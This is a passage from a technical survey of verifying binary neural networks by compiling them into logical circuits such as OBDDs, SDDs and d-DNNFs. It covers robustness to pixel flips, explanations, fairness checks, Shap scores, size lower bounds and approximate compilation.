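When ε is 0, a network that fails at one distance also fails at every larger distance, because the larger regions contain the same bad input. This doesn't hold for other values of ε. Around the 88% network's image of a 1, the share of bad inputs is 15.9% at distance 2, 21.1% at distance 3 and 17.6% at distance 4. With a tolerance of 20%, a search that starts at 3 returns 2, while one that starts at 4 returns at least 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the result as only locally maximal.

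In the 2021 tests with ε = 0, eight of the 88% network's ten images were safe up to distance 6. All eight also stopped at 6 when ε was 3%, which suggests that the search had an upper limit, so 6 is best read as a lower bound. The image of a 1 failed after one flip. The 100-pixel network with one layer of 100 neurons was much less robust. It misread four of the images before any flips, two more failed after one flip, and the best result was a distance of 4.

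In 2021 Zhang and colleagues counted an input as bad if the network didn't give the correct digit. The 2023 version instead counts an input as bad if the network's answer differs from its answer on the original image, so an image that the network misclassifies can still have a large safe distance. By this measure, the 87% network's safe distances for ten images ranged from 1 to 6 with ε = 0, and nine of the ten reached 6 with ε = 3%.

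### Freeing a few pixels

A region with k free pixels contains 2^k images. Such a region suits changes in a known place, such as a damaged row of a camera sensor, because the free pixels can take any pattern. In the 2021 tests, all 80 cases finished with up to 25 free pixels, and 47 finished with 30.

A region defined by free pixels can be harder to compile than a Hamming region with more images. With 30 free pixels, which give about 1.07 billion images, the 88% network took 41 seconds to compile and produced 2,355,023 nodes. The Hamming region at distance 4 has almost 15 times as many images, but took 6.6 seconds and produced 86,413 nodes. Changing all 30 free pixels together can move a neuron's sum by up to 60, so more neurons can cross their thresholds.

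A network can also classify an image correctly throughout one kind of region but not the other. The 88% network classifies its image of a 0 correctly after any change of up to six pixels. When Zhang and colleagues let the 28 pixels of the top row vary, 34,984 of the 268,435,456 possible patterns produced a wrong answer. Each of those patterns must flip at least seven pixels, since the Hamming proof rules out errors with fewer flips.

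## Putting verification questions to the compiled form

Once a network or region is compiled, checking a property means running an algorithm on the compiled form. Most of these algorithms combine a few basic operations, such as conditioning, conjunction and counting. The table compares their running times with those for answering the same question from the network's weights. Running times in the middle column are relative to the size of the compiled form.

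| Question | On the compiled form | On the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| How many flips change this decision? | linear on an OBDD | coNP-complete |
| How many flips does it take on average? | repeated conjunctions, exponential at worst | PP-hard |
| How many inputs break a rule? | linear, after conjoining the rule | as hard as model counting |
| Can switching an input on ever turn the output off? | polynomial | as hard as SAT |
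| Does an input have no effect at all? | linear on an SDD | as hard as SAT, even for one neuron |
| Do two networks always agree? | polynomial, with a shared order or vtree | as hard as SAT |
| Which features force this decision? | one linear test per feature | one SAT problem per feature |
| What is each feature's Shap score? | polynomial, if features are independent | as hard as model counting |

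### Robustness of one input

Shi and colleagues define the robustness of a decision as the smallest number of input bits one must flip to change it. This is the Hamming distance to the nearest input with the opposite output. If the network gives the same output on every input, the robustness is infinite.

On an OBDD, a computer can find this number by working upwards from the end points. For an input on which the network fires, "do not fire" has the value 0 because no more flips are needed, and "fire" has the value ∞. Every other node has the value

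min(value of the branch the input takes, 1 + value of the other branch).

For the example neuron on the input A = B = 1, C = 0, the calculation is

| Node | Keep the bit | Flip the bit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | fire: ∞ | do not fire: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B₀ (A is off) | go to C: 1 | do not fire: 1 + 0 | 1 |
| B₁ (A is on) | fire: ∞ | go to C: 1 + 1 | 2 |
| A | go to B₁: 2 | go to B₀: 1 + 1 | 2 |

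Therefore, no single flip can change the decision, but some pairs of flips can. For an input on which the neuron doesn't fire, the end points swap values. Each node needs one calculation, so the time is linear in the number of nodes. Shi and colleagues took this method from *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), which first used compiled diagrams to verify classifiers as well as explain them.

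Without a compiled form, a SAT solver can check whether flipping at most k pixels of an image can change the network's decision. A binary search for the smallest such k takes about eight solver calls for a 256-pixel image, so for a handful of images this may well be less work than compiling the network.

### Average robustness over all inputs

Shi and colleagues also average the robustness over all 2^n inputs. Their algorithm doesn't go through the inputs one by one. It starts with the set of inputs on which the network fires, H₁, and repeatedly removes the inputs at its edge. An input stays in the next set, H₂, only if all its one-flip neighbours are also in H₁. In general,

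H_k = the conjunction, over every variable X, of (H_{k−1} with X on) and (H_{k−1} with X off).

H_k contains exactly the inputs that make the network fire and have robustness of at least k. Subtracting the size of H_{k+1} from the size of H_k gives the number of these inputs with robustness exactly k. The algorithm stops when it reaches an empty set, then runs again on the inputs where the network doesn't fire.

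The example neuron fires on four inputs. Of these, only A = B = 1, C = 0 has three firing neighbours, so H₂ contains that input alone and H₃ is empty. That input has a robustness of 2, and the other three firing inputs have a robustness of 1. The non-firing inputs have the same pattern, so the average robustness over all eight inputs is (6 × 1 + 2 × 2)/8 = 1.25 and the maximum is 2.

Each round on a 256-pixel network conjoins up to 512 conditioned circuits, and a network with a maximum robustness of 27 needs 27 rounds. The circuit can grow with every conjunction, so the circuits for the sets H_k may be large even if the network's own circuit is small. Shi and colleagues note that the whole sequence can take exponential time.

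Computing average robustness is in general at least as hard as counting the solutions of a CNF formula. If we add a new variable to any such formula and require it to be on, every satisfying input is one flip from failing, so the total robustness of these inputs equals the number of solutions.

### Two digit networks with similar accuracy

The algorithm worked on the two compiled networks that distinguish 1s from 2s. They have the same architecture, but Shi and colleagues trained them from different random seeds.

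| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness over all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, but their average robustness over all images differs by a factor of more than three. On test images the factor is only 1.7. Flipping a single pixel also changes Network 2's answer on some test images of both digits.

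The average robustness over all images almost entirely reflects robustness on speckle, and a useless classifier can score very well on it. For example, a classifier that answers "1" only for the completely white image has an average robustness of about 128, because a random image has about 128 black pixels and all of them would have to flip to change the classifier's answer.

A high average can also be a sign that a classifier strongly favors one class. The filters in these two networks skip the last three rows and columns, so the output depends on at most 169 pixels. By a classical theorem about Hamming distance, a classifier of 169 pixels that divides the images evenly between two classes averages at most just under six flips. Network 1 averages 11.77, so by the same theorem it gives the same answer to at least 95% of all images. Almost all possible images are speckle, so part of the network's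 apparent robustness comes from how it classifies speckle.

The test-image average is much more relevant to how the network will be used and easier to compute, since it needs only the linear-time method for single inputs. Network 1 is more robust by both measures, but two networks are too few to show that the uniform average generally predicts robustness on real images. The main advantage of the uniform average is that it doesn't depend on the choice of test images.

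### Counting violations

To count the inputs that violate a rule, one conjoins the compiled network with a formula for the violation and counts the inputs that satisfy both. To measure robustness in a region, Zhang and colleagues subtract the number of inputs assigned to the correct class from the total number in the region. They also count the inputs assigned to a specific wrong class, since some errors matter more than others. For example, mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable even if mistaking a tree for a car is not.

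Within two pixel flips of the image of a 1, the 88% network's only wrong answer was 2, and near the image of a 5 it was 3. The network therefore isn't robust around the 1, but it still satisfies a rule such as "never read this 1 as a 7" there. Compilation took most of the time in these experiments, and the remaining analysis usually took less than ten seconds.

### Monotone and unused inputs

A function is monotone in an input if switching that input on can never turn the output off. One might require a loan classifier to be monotone in "has repaid earlier loans". The check fixes the input to 0 in one copy of the circuit and to 1 in another, then tests whether the first copy implies the second. The example neuron reduces to "B and not C" when A is off and to "B or not C" when A is on. The first implies the second, so the neuron is monotone in A. For C the implication runs the other way, so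 switching C on can turn the neuron off but never on. Shih and colleagues report that one can test an OBDD for monotonicity in all its inputs in quadratic time.

If the two copies are equivalent, the input has no effect, and it doesn't appear in a reduced OBDD. Shi and colleagues checked every input pixel of their network for telling 0s from 1s this way and found that most were monotone in one direction or the other. Many pixels along the right and bottom edges had no effect because of the filter layout. A block near the middle also had no effect, though this would not be apparent from the weights alone. Those pixels reach the output only through one position in the second convolution layer, and the output doesn't depend on that position.

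### Comparing two networks

Two networks are equivalent if their reduced OBDDs, built with the same variable order, are identical. If they differ, one can build a circuit that is true wherever their outputs disagree, then count or list the inputs that satisfy it. Chan and Darwiche proposed this use for naive Bayes classifiers, to test whether two are equivalent and to describe where they differ.

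This is useful for checking a compressed network against the original. Truncating all the decimals of the example neuron's weights gave A − C ≥ 0, which is wrong on two inputs. The disagreement circuit simplifies to "B is off, and A and C are equal", which describes both errors. A developer could then check whether such inputs occur in practice. The method needs compiled forms of both networks.

### Features that force a decision

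A prime-implicant explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set of feature values that forces the decision whatever the other features are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. For the example neuron, the input A = B = C = 1 has only one explanation, A = B = 1. The input A = B = 1, C = 0 has three, because any two of its values are enough to force the decision.

An algorithm can find one explanation by freeing the features one at a time and testing each time whether the output is still constant over all settings of the freed features. If it is, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again. On an OBDD, each test takes linear time. The resulting set of fixed features is minimal, but a different order of features might lead to a smaller set.

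Finding the smallest explanation or all of them takes more work. Shih and colleagues use a recursive algorithm that starts at the top variable of the OBDD. It conjoins the two branches to find the explanations that don't need this variable, then searches the branch the input follows to find those that do. They tried it on a naive Bayes classifier that predicts a US House member's party from 16 votes with 91% accuracy. Its OBDD had 630 nodes, and computing all of a decision's explanations took about 0.02 seconds on average. One Republican's classification had 30 explanations, and even the shortest contained nine votes.

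Shi and colleagues found much shorter explanations, relative to the number of features, in their network for classifying images of 0s and 1s. For one correctly classified 0, fixing just three white pixels makes the network output 0 for all 2^253 ways of filling in the rest of the image. They filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also used the explanation for an image of a 1 to make an image that looked like a 0 but was classified as a 1. The network's high test accuracy gave little sign that three pixels could determine its output.

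A decision can have exponentially many explanations. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, avoid listing them by working with the complete reason, which joins all of them with "or". They show how to extract it as a circuit in linear time from a suitable compiled form. Their example is a classifier that admits college applicants who pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of four further conditions: they have applied before, have a good grade average, have work experience, or come from a rich hometown. Susan passed the exam, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but is a first-time applicant without work experience. The complete reason for admitting her is

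passed the exam and (good grades or rich hometown).

Passing the exam appears in both of the applicant's sufficient reasons, so it is necessary, and changing it alone would change the decision. The circuit also shows that she would still be admitted with poor grades, because of the exam and her hometown.

These explanations require a compiled form small enough to use. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that mostly compute explanations directly, reports that the exponential worst case for compiled forms is common in practice. When only a few explanations are needed, running the solver is often better.

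### Fairness towards a protected feature

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or race, can change the decision. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. Checking a single decision doesn't require compilation when there are few protected features. With one yes/no feature, for example, it takes two runs of the network. Compilation helps with the harder question of whether any biased decision exists, which is the same as whether the output ever depends on a protected feature.

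Suppose hometown is the protected feature in the admissions example. Susan's admission is not biased, because the exam and her grades are enough without it. But her other sufficient reason includes hometown. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that when some but not all of a decision's sufficient reasons include a protected feature, the classifier must make a biased decision on someone else. In this example, the biased decisions are on first-time applicants who passed the exam but have neither good grades nor work experience. Two of the 32 possible applicants fit this description, one from a rich hometown and one not. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) gives a way to compute a formula for all the biased decisions at once, which a user can also query to find what the affected applicants have in common.

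These tests can give wrong answers when some combinations of features are impossible. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes a bonus rule with separate inputs for "male" and "female". The rule pays anyone who has met their goals and is male, or has met their goals and is female. Changing "male" alone can change the output, but only by creating an employee who is neither. Every employee allowed in the example is male or female, so the rule depends only on the goals and is fair.

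Ignoring the constraints can also hide unfairness. In another of their examples, an adoption agency may consider whether a child is the same race as each parent, but not whether the parents are the same race as each other. Its rule approves a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. When all three match, the child's match with both parents seems to explain the approval. But any two matches imply the third, so the rule approves exactly the couples who are the same race as each other. Conjoining the constraints with the compiled classifier removes the impossible cases, but someone has to list the constraints first.

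Even with the right constraints, a test that changes only protected features can miss proxies, which are unprotected features that carry much the same information. For example, a postcode may stand in for race. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses background knowledge to identify features that act as unjustified proxies. Whether a proxy is justified depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the circuit alone.

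### Shap scores

A sufficient reason only separates the features that force a decision from the rest. Shap scores instead give each feature a number for how much it moved the output. Let E(S) be the probability that the output is 1 when the features in S keep their actual values and the others are random. With n features, the score of feature F is

the sum, over all sets S of other features, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S and F) − E(S)].

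The first bracket is a weight that depends only on the size of S. On the input A = B = C = 1, with each random bit equally likely to be 0 or 1, the example neuron gives

| Features that keep their values | Probability of firing |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| A, or B | 3/4 |
| C | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

The scores are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and −1/6 for C. They add up to 1/2, the difference between the actual output and the average output. The score for C is negative because having C on makes firing less likely.

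The definition sums over 2^(n−1) sets for each feature. Arenas and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic decomposable circuits, which Bertossi and León applied to their compiled network. Since the weight depends only on the size of S, the algorithm computes one total per gate for each size k, which is the sum of the gate's probabilities over all sets of k of its variables. At a smooth, deterministic or-gate, it adds the totals of the branches. At an and-gate, it multiplies the total for size i on one side by the total for size k − i on the other, then adds the products for every i. This works because the two sides share no variables and the features are independent. Running the calculation once with F fixed and once with F random gives the differences in the formula.

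This algorithm cut Bertossi and León's scoring time from hours to minutes, and the scores were identical to those computed directly from the network.

The algorithm requires independent features, which affects what these scores mean. Five of the 13 inputs record which of five kinds of location a block has, so exactly one should be on. The uniform distribution treats all 32 settings of these inputs as equally likely, though 27 of them are impossible. When S contains none of these five inputs, about 84% of the housing blocks averaged in E(S) can't exist. Bertossi and León acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features, and they suggest using logical constraints to add domain knowledge. The scores are exact for the uniform distribution, but another distribution could change them.

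### Turning a safety rule into a query

Many rules have the form "in situation P, the output must not be Q". A verifier can check such a rule by writing P as a formula over the inputs, conjoining it with the compiled circuit for output Q, and testing whether any input satisfies the result. For the rule that the admissions classifier never admits anyone who failed the exam, no input satisfies the conjunction, so the rule holds. If some input did, the verifier could use the same circuit to count and list the violations.

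One can check rules that compare several inputs by using several copies of the network. *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) takes this approach, translating a Bayesian network into Boolean logic for a SAT solver. To check that a feature pushes the prediction in only one direction, the solver searches for three increasing values of the feature across which the prediction rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

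In these examples each input has a meaning, such as an exam result, but an individual pixel doesn't. For the rule "brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead", P would have to be a formula that is true on exactly the images that show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write such a formula. It would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so anyone who had it wouldn't need the network to detect pedestrians. People also disagree about blurred or partly hidden figures, so there may be no single correct formula.

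One substitute is to take labelled photographs of pedestrians and verify the network's behaviour in a region around each. This replaces the rule with a claim about small changes to those photographs. Another is to let a second network define "pedestrian". A proof would then show only that the first network brakes whenever the second detects someone, and both could miss the same person.

The digit network has this problem at a much smaller scale. Shi and colleagues had a circuit that matched it exactly on all 2^256 images, but they couldn't use the circuit to check whether the network ever classifies a 1 as a 0, because they had no formula for "looks like a 1". The circuit identified the three decisive pixels, but a person still had to look at the finished image to see that the answer was wrong.

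## When the exact form is too large: lower bounds and approximation

When a compilation runs out of memory, either the compiler missed a small circuit or none exists. For some functions, lower bounds prove that every circuit of a given form is large. The user must then change the network, restrict the inputs or accept an approximate circuit, which supports fewer claims than an exact one.

### Why one neuron is already hard

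Shi and colleagues credit Shih and colleagues with the proof that compiling a single neuron is NP-hard. The reason is a link to subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the answer is yes for a target of 8 and no for 9.

To test the target 8, take the neuron

3A + 5B + 7C + D ≥ 9.

Input D adds only 1, so it can change the output only when the other inputs add up to exactly 8, which happens when A and B are on and C is off. For the target 9, the threshold becomes 10 and D never affects the output. A reduced OBDD leaves out inputs that have no effect, so checking whether D appears in the compiled diagram answers the subset sum question. A compiler that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve subset sum in polynomial time.

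This argument concerns the time a compiler needs and leaves open whether every neuron has a small diagram that is hard to find. Abío and colleagues give a short proof that some neurons have no small diagram unless NP equals coNP, which few researchers expect. If every neuron had a small diagram, the diagram could serve as a short, checkable proof that no subset reaches the target.

### A neuron with no small OBDD

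Hosaka, Takenaga and Yajima, in *On the Size of Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams Representing Threshold Functions* (1994), reached the same conclusion without any unproven assumption. They first fixed the variable order. Suppose a neuron has the weights 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4 and the threshold 7, and its diagram reads the inputs in that order. The first three inputs can add up to any number from 0 to 7. Each of these eight sums needs its own node, because for any sum s, the last three inputs can add exactly 7 − s, which reaches the threshold from s but not from any smaller sum. With n inputs, this pattern requires 2^(n/2) nodes at the middle level, as many as the general upper bound allows.

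The same function has a small diagram if equal weights are read together, as 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4. After the two 1s, all the remaining weights are even, so the diagram only needs to record whether at least one of the two inputs was on. No level needs more than three nodes. With 256 inputs, the bad order needs 2^128 nodes at one level, while the good order needs at most 768 in total. The gap was far smaller in Chan and Darwiche's tests, where the worst order at most about doubled the size of the diagram.

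Hosaka and colleagues arrange k² inputs in a square grid to make the decision diagram large under every variable order. Each row and each column has its own power of two, and an input's weight is the sum of its row and column values. The threshold is half the total weight. For k = 4, the row values are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and the column values are 16, 32, 64 and 128, so the threshold is 510.

Whatever order the diagram reads the inputs in, at some point it has read inputs from exactly half of the rows and at most half of the columns, or the reverse. Suppose it has just reached its second row. We can choose one input it has read from each of the two rows and turn off any others it has read. The two chosen inputs have four possible settings, each with a different sum because their row values differ. From each setting, the total can still reach exactly 510 if the unread inputs are set so that every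 row and column has exactly two inputs on. In the table below, the diagram has read only the top two inputs in the +16 column.

| | +16 | +32 | +64 | +128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | on | off | off | on |
| +2 | off | off | on | on |
| +4 | off | on | on | off |
| +8 | on | on | off | off |

The lower left quarter is the reverse of the upper left quarter, and the right half is the reverse of the left half. The same construction works for the other three settings. The completion that brings one setting exactly to the threshold leaves any setting with a smaller sum below it, so no two settings can share a node. In general, some level has at least 2^(k/2) nodes, or 2^(√n/2) for n inputs.

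In *Size and Variable Ordering of OBDDs Representing Threshold Functions* (1997), Takenaga, Nouzoe and Yajima raised the bound to order n·2^(c·n^(1−ε)), where c and ε are constants. When ε is small, the exponent grows almost in proportion to n. They also showed that ranking the inputs by weight is not enough to find a good variable order.

### Changing the form does not always help

De Colnet (2021) proved in *A Lower Bound on DNNF Encodings of Pseudo-Boolean Constraints* that some neurons have no small SDD or d-DNNF, although these forms are small for some functions with huge OBDDs. The hard neurons have the same grid of weights but a lower threshold, which is 255 in the four-by-four case. The weighted sum equals 255 whenever each row and each column has exactly one input on.

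The proof uses the fact that an and-gate in a DNNF combines separate sets of variables. A DNNF with s gates yields at most s "rectangles" that together cover every input on which the neuron fires. A rectangle divides the variables into two parts, each with at least a third of them, and accepts any allowed setting of one part together with any allowed setting of the other. Combining part of one rook pattern with part of another usually puts two rooks in the same row or column, so each rectangle can contain only a small share of the k! patterns. Covering them all therefore takes a number of rectangles exponential in k, and the DNNF needs at least that many gates. The bound also applies to OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs, which are special cases of DNNFs.

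### Worst cases and trained neurons

These theorems guarantee little at the sizes that people have compiled. The any-order bound of Hosaka and colleagues gives a level with at least 256 nodes for a neuron with 256 inputs, 16,384 for 784 inputs, and about 10^15 for 10,000. The bounds rule out a method that produces a manageable diagram for every large neuron, but every neuron in the digit networks could still have one.

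The hard neurons also have unusually large weights. With 256 inputs, the largest weight in the grid is over two billion. A neuron with integer weights has an OBDD of at most nW nodes, so a function that needs an exponentially large OBDD can't be written with small weights. A neuron whose weights are all +1 or −1 is therefore never hard by itself.

Exponential growth is a real concern, since the exact forms of Chan and Darwiche's random classifiers grew at almost the worst-case rate. The trained digit networks of Shi and colleagues, however, had small SDDs.

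For a BNN, the difficulty comes from combining neurons. In *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas*, Mengel (2016) proved unconditionally that some CNF formulas have no small DNNF, even under restrictions on several measures of graph width. A BNN with one hidden layer can compute any CNF formula, so some of these networks have no small DNNF either.

### Width matters more than depth

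*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that a BNN's exact Shap scores can be computed in polynomial time if the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer, is limited. Limiting the depth instead does not help, since the problem is already hard with one hidden layer.

The proof compiles the BNN into a tensor train. This form has a row of matrices, with one matrix for each possible value of each input. An input's value selects its matrix, and multiplying the selected matrices gives the output. An OBDD can be written this way with matrices that only record which node comes next, so the size of the matrices corresponds to the number of nodes at a level. For a BNN of width W whose neurons need at most R true literals to fire, the compilation takes time

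R^W × a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs.

Depth affects only the polynomial factor, while each extra neuron in a layer can multiply the time by R. If R is 10, R^W is 100,000 for five neurons and 10^50 for fifty. R can be as large as the number of inputs n, which makes the bound about n^W. This is polynomial for any fixed width, but the degree grows with the width. If both R and W stay small, the degree doesn't depend on either, and even a very deep network with many inputs is manageable.

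Unless P = NP, the hardness result also rules out a polynomial-time compiler from BNNs with one hidden layer to d-DNNFs, OBDDs or SDDs. Shap scores can be computed in polynomial time on a d-DNNF when the features are independent, so a polynomial-time compiler to d-DNNFs would make the Shap scores of these BNNs computable in polynomial time too.

An OBDD that tracks the first layer's counts, stopping each at R, needs at most (R + 1)^W nodes at each level. Narrow BNNs with low thresholds therefore have fairly small OBDDs, and so fairly small SDDs and d-DNNFs.

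The theory agrees with the measurements of BDD4BNN, in which width affected compilation time more than the number of layers did, but it doesn't predict the actual times. For 50 neurons with thresholds around 50, R^W is about 10^85, yet BDD4BNN compiled regions for networks of that width in seconds.

Restricting weights to +1 and −1 matters here, as does width. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* cites earlier proofs that computing exact Shap scores is intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with 0/1 inputs and unrestricted weights. Tensor trains also improve on the d-DNNF algorithm for Shap scores by not requiring independent features. The features can follow any joint distribution that a tensor train can represent, such as a Markov chain, where each feature depends on the one before it.

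### Rounding the weights

The simplest approximation is to keep fewer digits of each weight. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons that read all 256 pixels of an image to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Averaged over ten neurons with different random starting weights, accuracy was 98.6% with two digits per weight and about 97.8% with one. The OBDDs grew exponentially with the number of digits kept, and at five digits, compilation ran out of memory for all ten neurons. Tests on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits gave similar results.

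This is good evidence that classifying digits does not require precise weights. It is much weaker evidence that the rounded neuron agrees with the original, because accuracy compares a neuron's answers with the correct labels. Two neurons with accuracies of 98.6% and 97.8% could disagree on up to 3.6% of the test images and on any number of images outside the test set.

A property proved for a rounded neuron may not hold for the original. For example, a neuron with three weights of 0.34 and a threshold of 1 fires only when all three inputs are on, for a sum of 1.02. Rounding the weights to 0.3 lowers that sum to 0.9, which is below the threshold. The rounded neuron therefore compiles to the constant 0, and a verifier would correctly prove that it never fires, although the original sometimes does.

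The same can happen with an error too rare for any test to find. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and 256 weights, all just above 1/256, so that it fires only when every input is on. Cutting the weights to two decimal places turns them all into 0, so the new neuron never fires. It differs from the original on only one of the 2^256 possible inputs.

Rounding doesn't change a neuron's answers if it can't move any sum across the threshold. Truncating the weights to two decimal places changes each one by less than 0.01, so the sum over 256 inputs changes by less than 2.56, and the threshold may change by up to 0.01. If every sum in a region is further than 2.57 from the threshold, the original and rounded neurons give the same answers there. This will rarely be true over all inputs. The other option is to deploy the rounded neuron itself, which seems reasonable here if 98.6% accuracy is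 enough.

### Diagrams built by boosting

Tang and colleagues avoid rounding by building diagrams with boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into an accurate one. They compared several ways of compiling the neurons in ten convolutional networks that tell 0s from 1s. They then joined each network's neuron circuits into one circuit and used it to find the average number of pixel flips needed to change a decision. The table gives averages over the ten networks.

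| How the neurons were compiled | Gates in the joined circuit | Time for the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting, same variable across each layer | 3,226 | 4,908 seconds |
| Older boosting method, variables may differ within a layer | 4,283 | 7,654 seconds |
| Exact OBDDs, smallest of 100 random orders | 5,093 | 6,412 seconds |
| Partial sums, two digits | 45,150 | over 10 hours |
| Partial sums, four digits | 57,246 | over 10 hours |

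Tang and colleagues' circuits were 37% smaller than those from exact OBDDs, and the test took 23% less time. The older boosting method also gave smaller circuits than the OBDDs, but its test was slower, so size was not the only factor in test time. None of the joined circuits is tractable yet, so we can't tell from the gate counts how large a compiled network would be.

The rounded weights gave by far the largest circuits, probably because of the partial-sum construction. With weights rounded to four digits, nearly every setting of a nine-pixel window has its own sum, which can require 511 nodes. An exact OBDD for nine inputs needs at most 67 nodes, including the two terminal nodes, when equivalent nodes are merged. Rounding helps when a neuron has hundreds of inputs, but these neurons had at most nine.

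The boosted diagrams in this experiment were exact. The algorithm stops once the share of wrong answers is below a chosen value ε. Tang and colleagues set ε to 1/2^n and ran the algorithm on all 2^n inputs, so it could stop only when every answer was correct. Accuracy fell from 99.73% to 99.22% before compilation, when they replaced the sigmoid activations with step activations.

A larger ε gives an approximate diagram. The size bound grows roughly with the square of ln(1/ε), so for a 256-input neuron, accepting an error of one in a thousand makes the bound hundreds of times smaller. But for a neuron that large, the algorithm would have to work from a sample, and its error guarantee would cover only that sample. The result would be a surrogate, like the simplified models that researchers fit to recurrent networks and language models.

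### What a small average error leaves open

If an approximate circuit and its network agree on three million random images, we can conclude with about 95% confidence that they disagree on at most a millionth of the 2^256 possible images. That still allows disagreement on about 10^71 images, which could include every image that looks like a digit.

De Colnet and Mengel (2020), in *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, distinguish two ways to measure error. A weak ε-approximation disagrees with the original function on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. A strong ε-approximation disagrees on at most ε times the number of inputs that make the original true. For the neuron with three weights of 0.34, the constant function 0 is a weak approximation with ε = 1/8. By the strong measure, its error is 1 because it misses the only input on which the neuron fires.

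The weak measure is especially unsuitable for rare failures. If one input in a billion is bad, the answer "no input is bad" is wrong on only that one. Auxiliary variables make this problem worse. The example neuron fires on four of its eight inputs. An encoding with ten extra variables has the same four solutions among 8,192 assignments, so the constant 0 seems almost always right.

A strong approximation gives a count with a relative error of at most ε. When ε is below 1, it also correctly shows whether any input satisfies the function. If the function has no solutions, the circuit must agree with it on every input, and if it has some, a circuit that missed them all would have a relative error of at least 1.

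This guarantee applies only to the function the circuit approximates. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a million inputs, and one of them breaks a safety rule. A circuit that omits only that input strongly approximates the network with ε equal to one millionth, but conjoining it with the condition for breaking the rule finds no violations. The compiler has to approximate the set of violations directly, which may be much harder.

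A single step neuron has a small, accurate OBDD approximation even when its exact OBDD is exponentially large. De Colnet and Mengel point out that Gopalan and colleagues had already shown that every knapsack function has a strong approximation by an OBDD of size polynomial in n and 1/ε. A knapsack function tests whether a sum of non-negative weights stays within a limit, and negating some inputs turns any step neuron into this form.

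Combining approximate neurons doesn't guarantee an accurate network. The result measures error over uniformly random inputs, but a neuron in a later layer receives the outputs of other neurons, which may take only a few of the possible combinations of values. An approximation that is wrong on a tiny share of all combinations could be wrong on every combination that occurs.

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) runs into a similar problem when compiling logical constraints, in this case the rules of Sudoku, into tensor trains. A tensor train's rank measures the size of its matrices. Exactly multiplying two tensor trains of rank r can produce rank r², so the method repeatedly compresses the result. For 9 by 9 boards, some heavily compressed circuits estimated the number of valid boards well but failed to pick out the valid boards in a test with 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid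 ones. The entries of such a circuit also only approximate 0 and 1, so it no longer represents a Boolean function that one could check for satisfying inputs.

De Colnet and Mengel proved that for any ε below 1/2, there are functions whose weak ε-approximations all need exponentially large d-DNNFs. One of the two constant answers is right on at least half of the inputs, so when ε is close to 1/2, a small d-DNNF for these functions can be hardly more accurate than a constant.

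They also found functions that are trivial to approximate weakly but hard to approximate strongly. Each function has n inputs and imposes about n/100 conditions, each requiring that an even number of certain inputs be on. Few inputs meet all the conditions, so the constant 0 is a good weak approximation when n is large. A strong approximation needs a d-DNNF with at least

(1 − ε) × 2^(n/100)/4

gates. In the proof, a d-DNNF divides the inputs it accepts into rectangles that don't overlap, and in each rectangle the correct inputs can outnumber the wrong ones by only a small amount. Tolerating more error barely helps. With 10,000 inputs, allowing an error of 99% still leaves a minimum of about 3 × 10^27 gates. With 256 inputs the formula gives fewer than two gates, so it says nothing about networks of the size compiled so far. De Colnet and Mengel leave open which functions have approximations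 that a compiler can find efficiently, and they single out neural networks as a case worth studying.

### Errors on one side only

An approximation can prove something if it errs in only one direction. A lower circuit is true only on inputs where the original function is true, though it may miss some of them. An upper circuit is true on all of those inputs and possibly others. When the original function describes the bad inputs, any input that makes the lower circuit true is bad, and if no input makes the upper circuit true, there are no bad inputs.

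| Result of the search | Lower circuit | Upper circuit |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a satisfying input | the network has a bad input | possible false alarm: run the network on it |
| It finds none | undecided | the network has no bad inputs |

Approximate compilation is one of the oldest ideas in knowledge compilation. De Colnet and Mengel trace it to work by Selman and Kautz in the 1990s, which sought the best approximations among Horn formulas, a restricted kind of CNF for which satisfiability is easy to decide.

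For a neuron with 0/1 inputs, rounding every weight down and the threshold up makes firing harder, which gives a lower circuit. Rounding every weight up and the threshold down gives an upper circuit. Rounding down means rounding towards minus infinity, so −1.05 becomes −1.1 at one decimal place. Cutting off decimals, as Shi and colleagues do, raises negative weights and lowers positive ones, so the result may be neither a lower nor an upper circuit.

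The number of inputs on which the original neuron fires must lie between the counts for the two circuits. For the example neuron, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, the counts are

| Decimal places | Lower neuron | Upper neuron | Fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A − 2C ≥ 1 | 2A + B − C ≥ 0 | 2 to 7 inputs |
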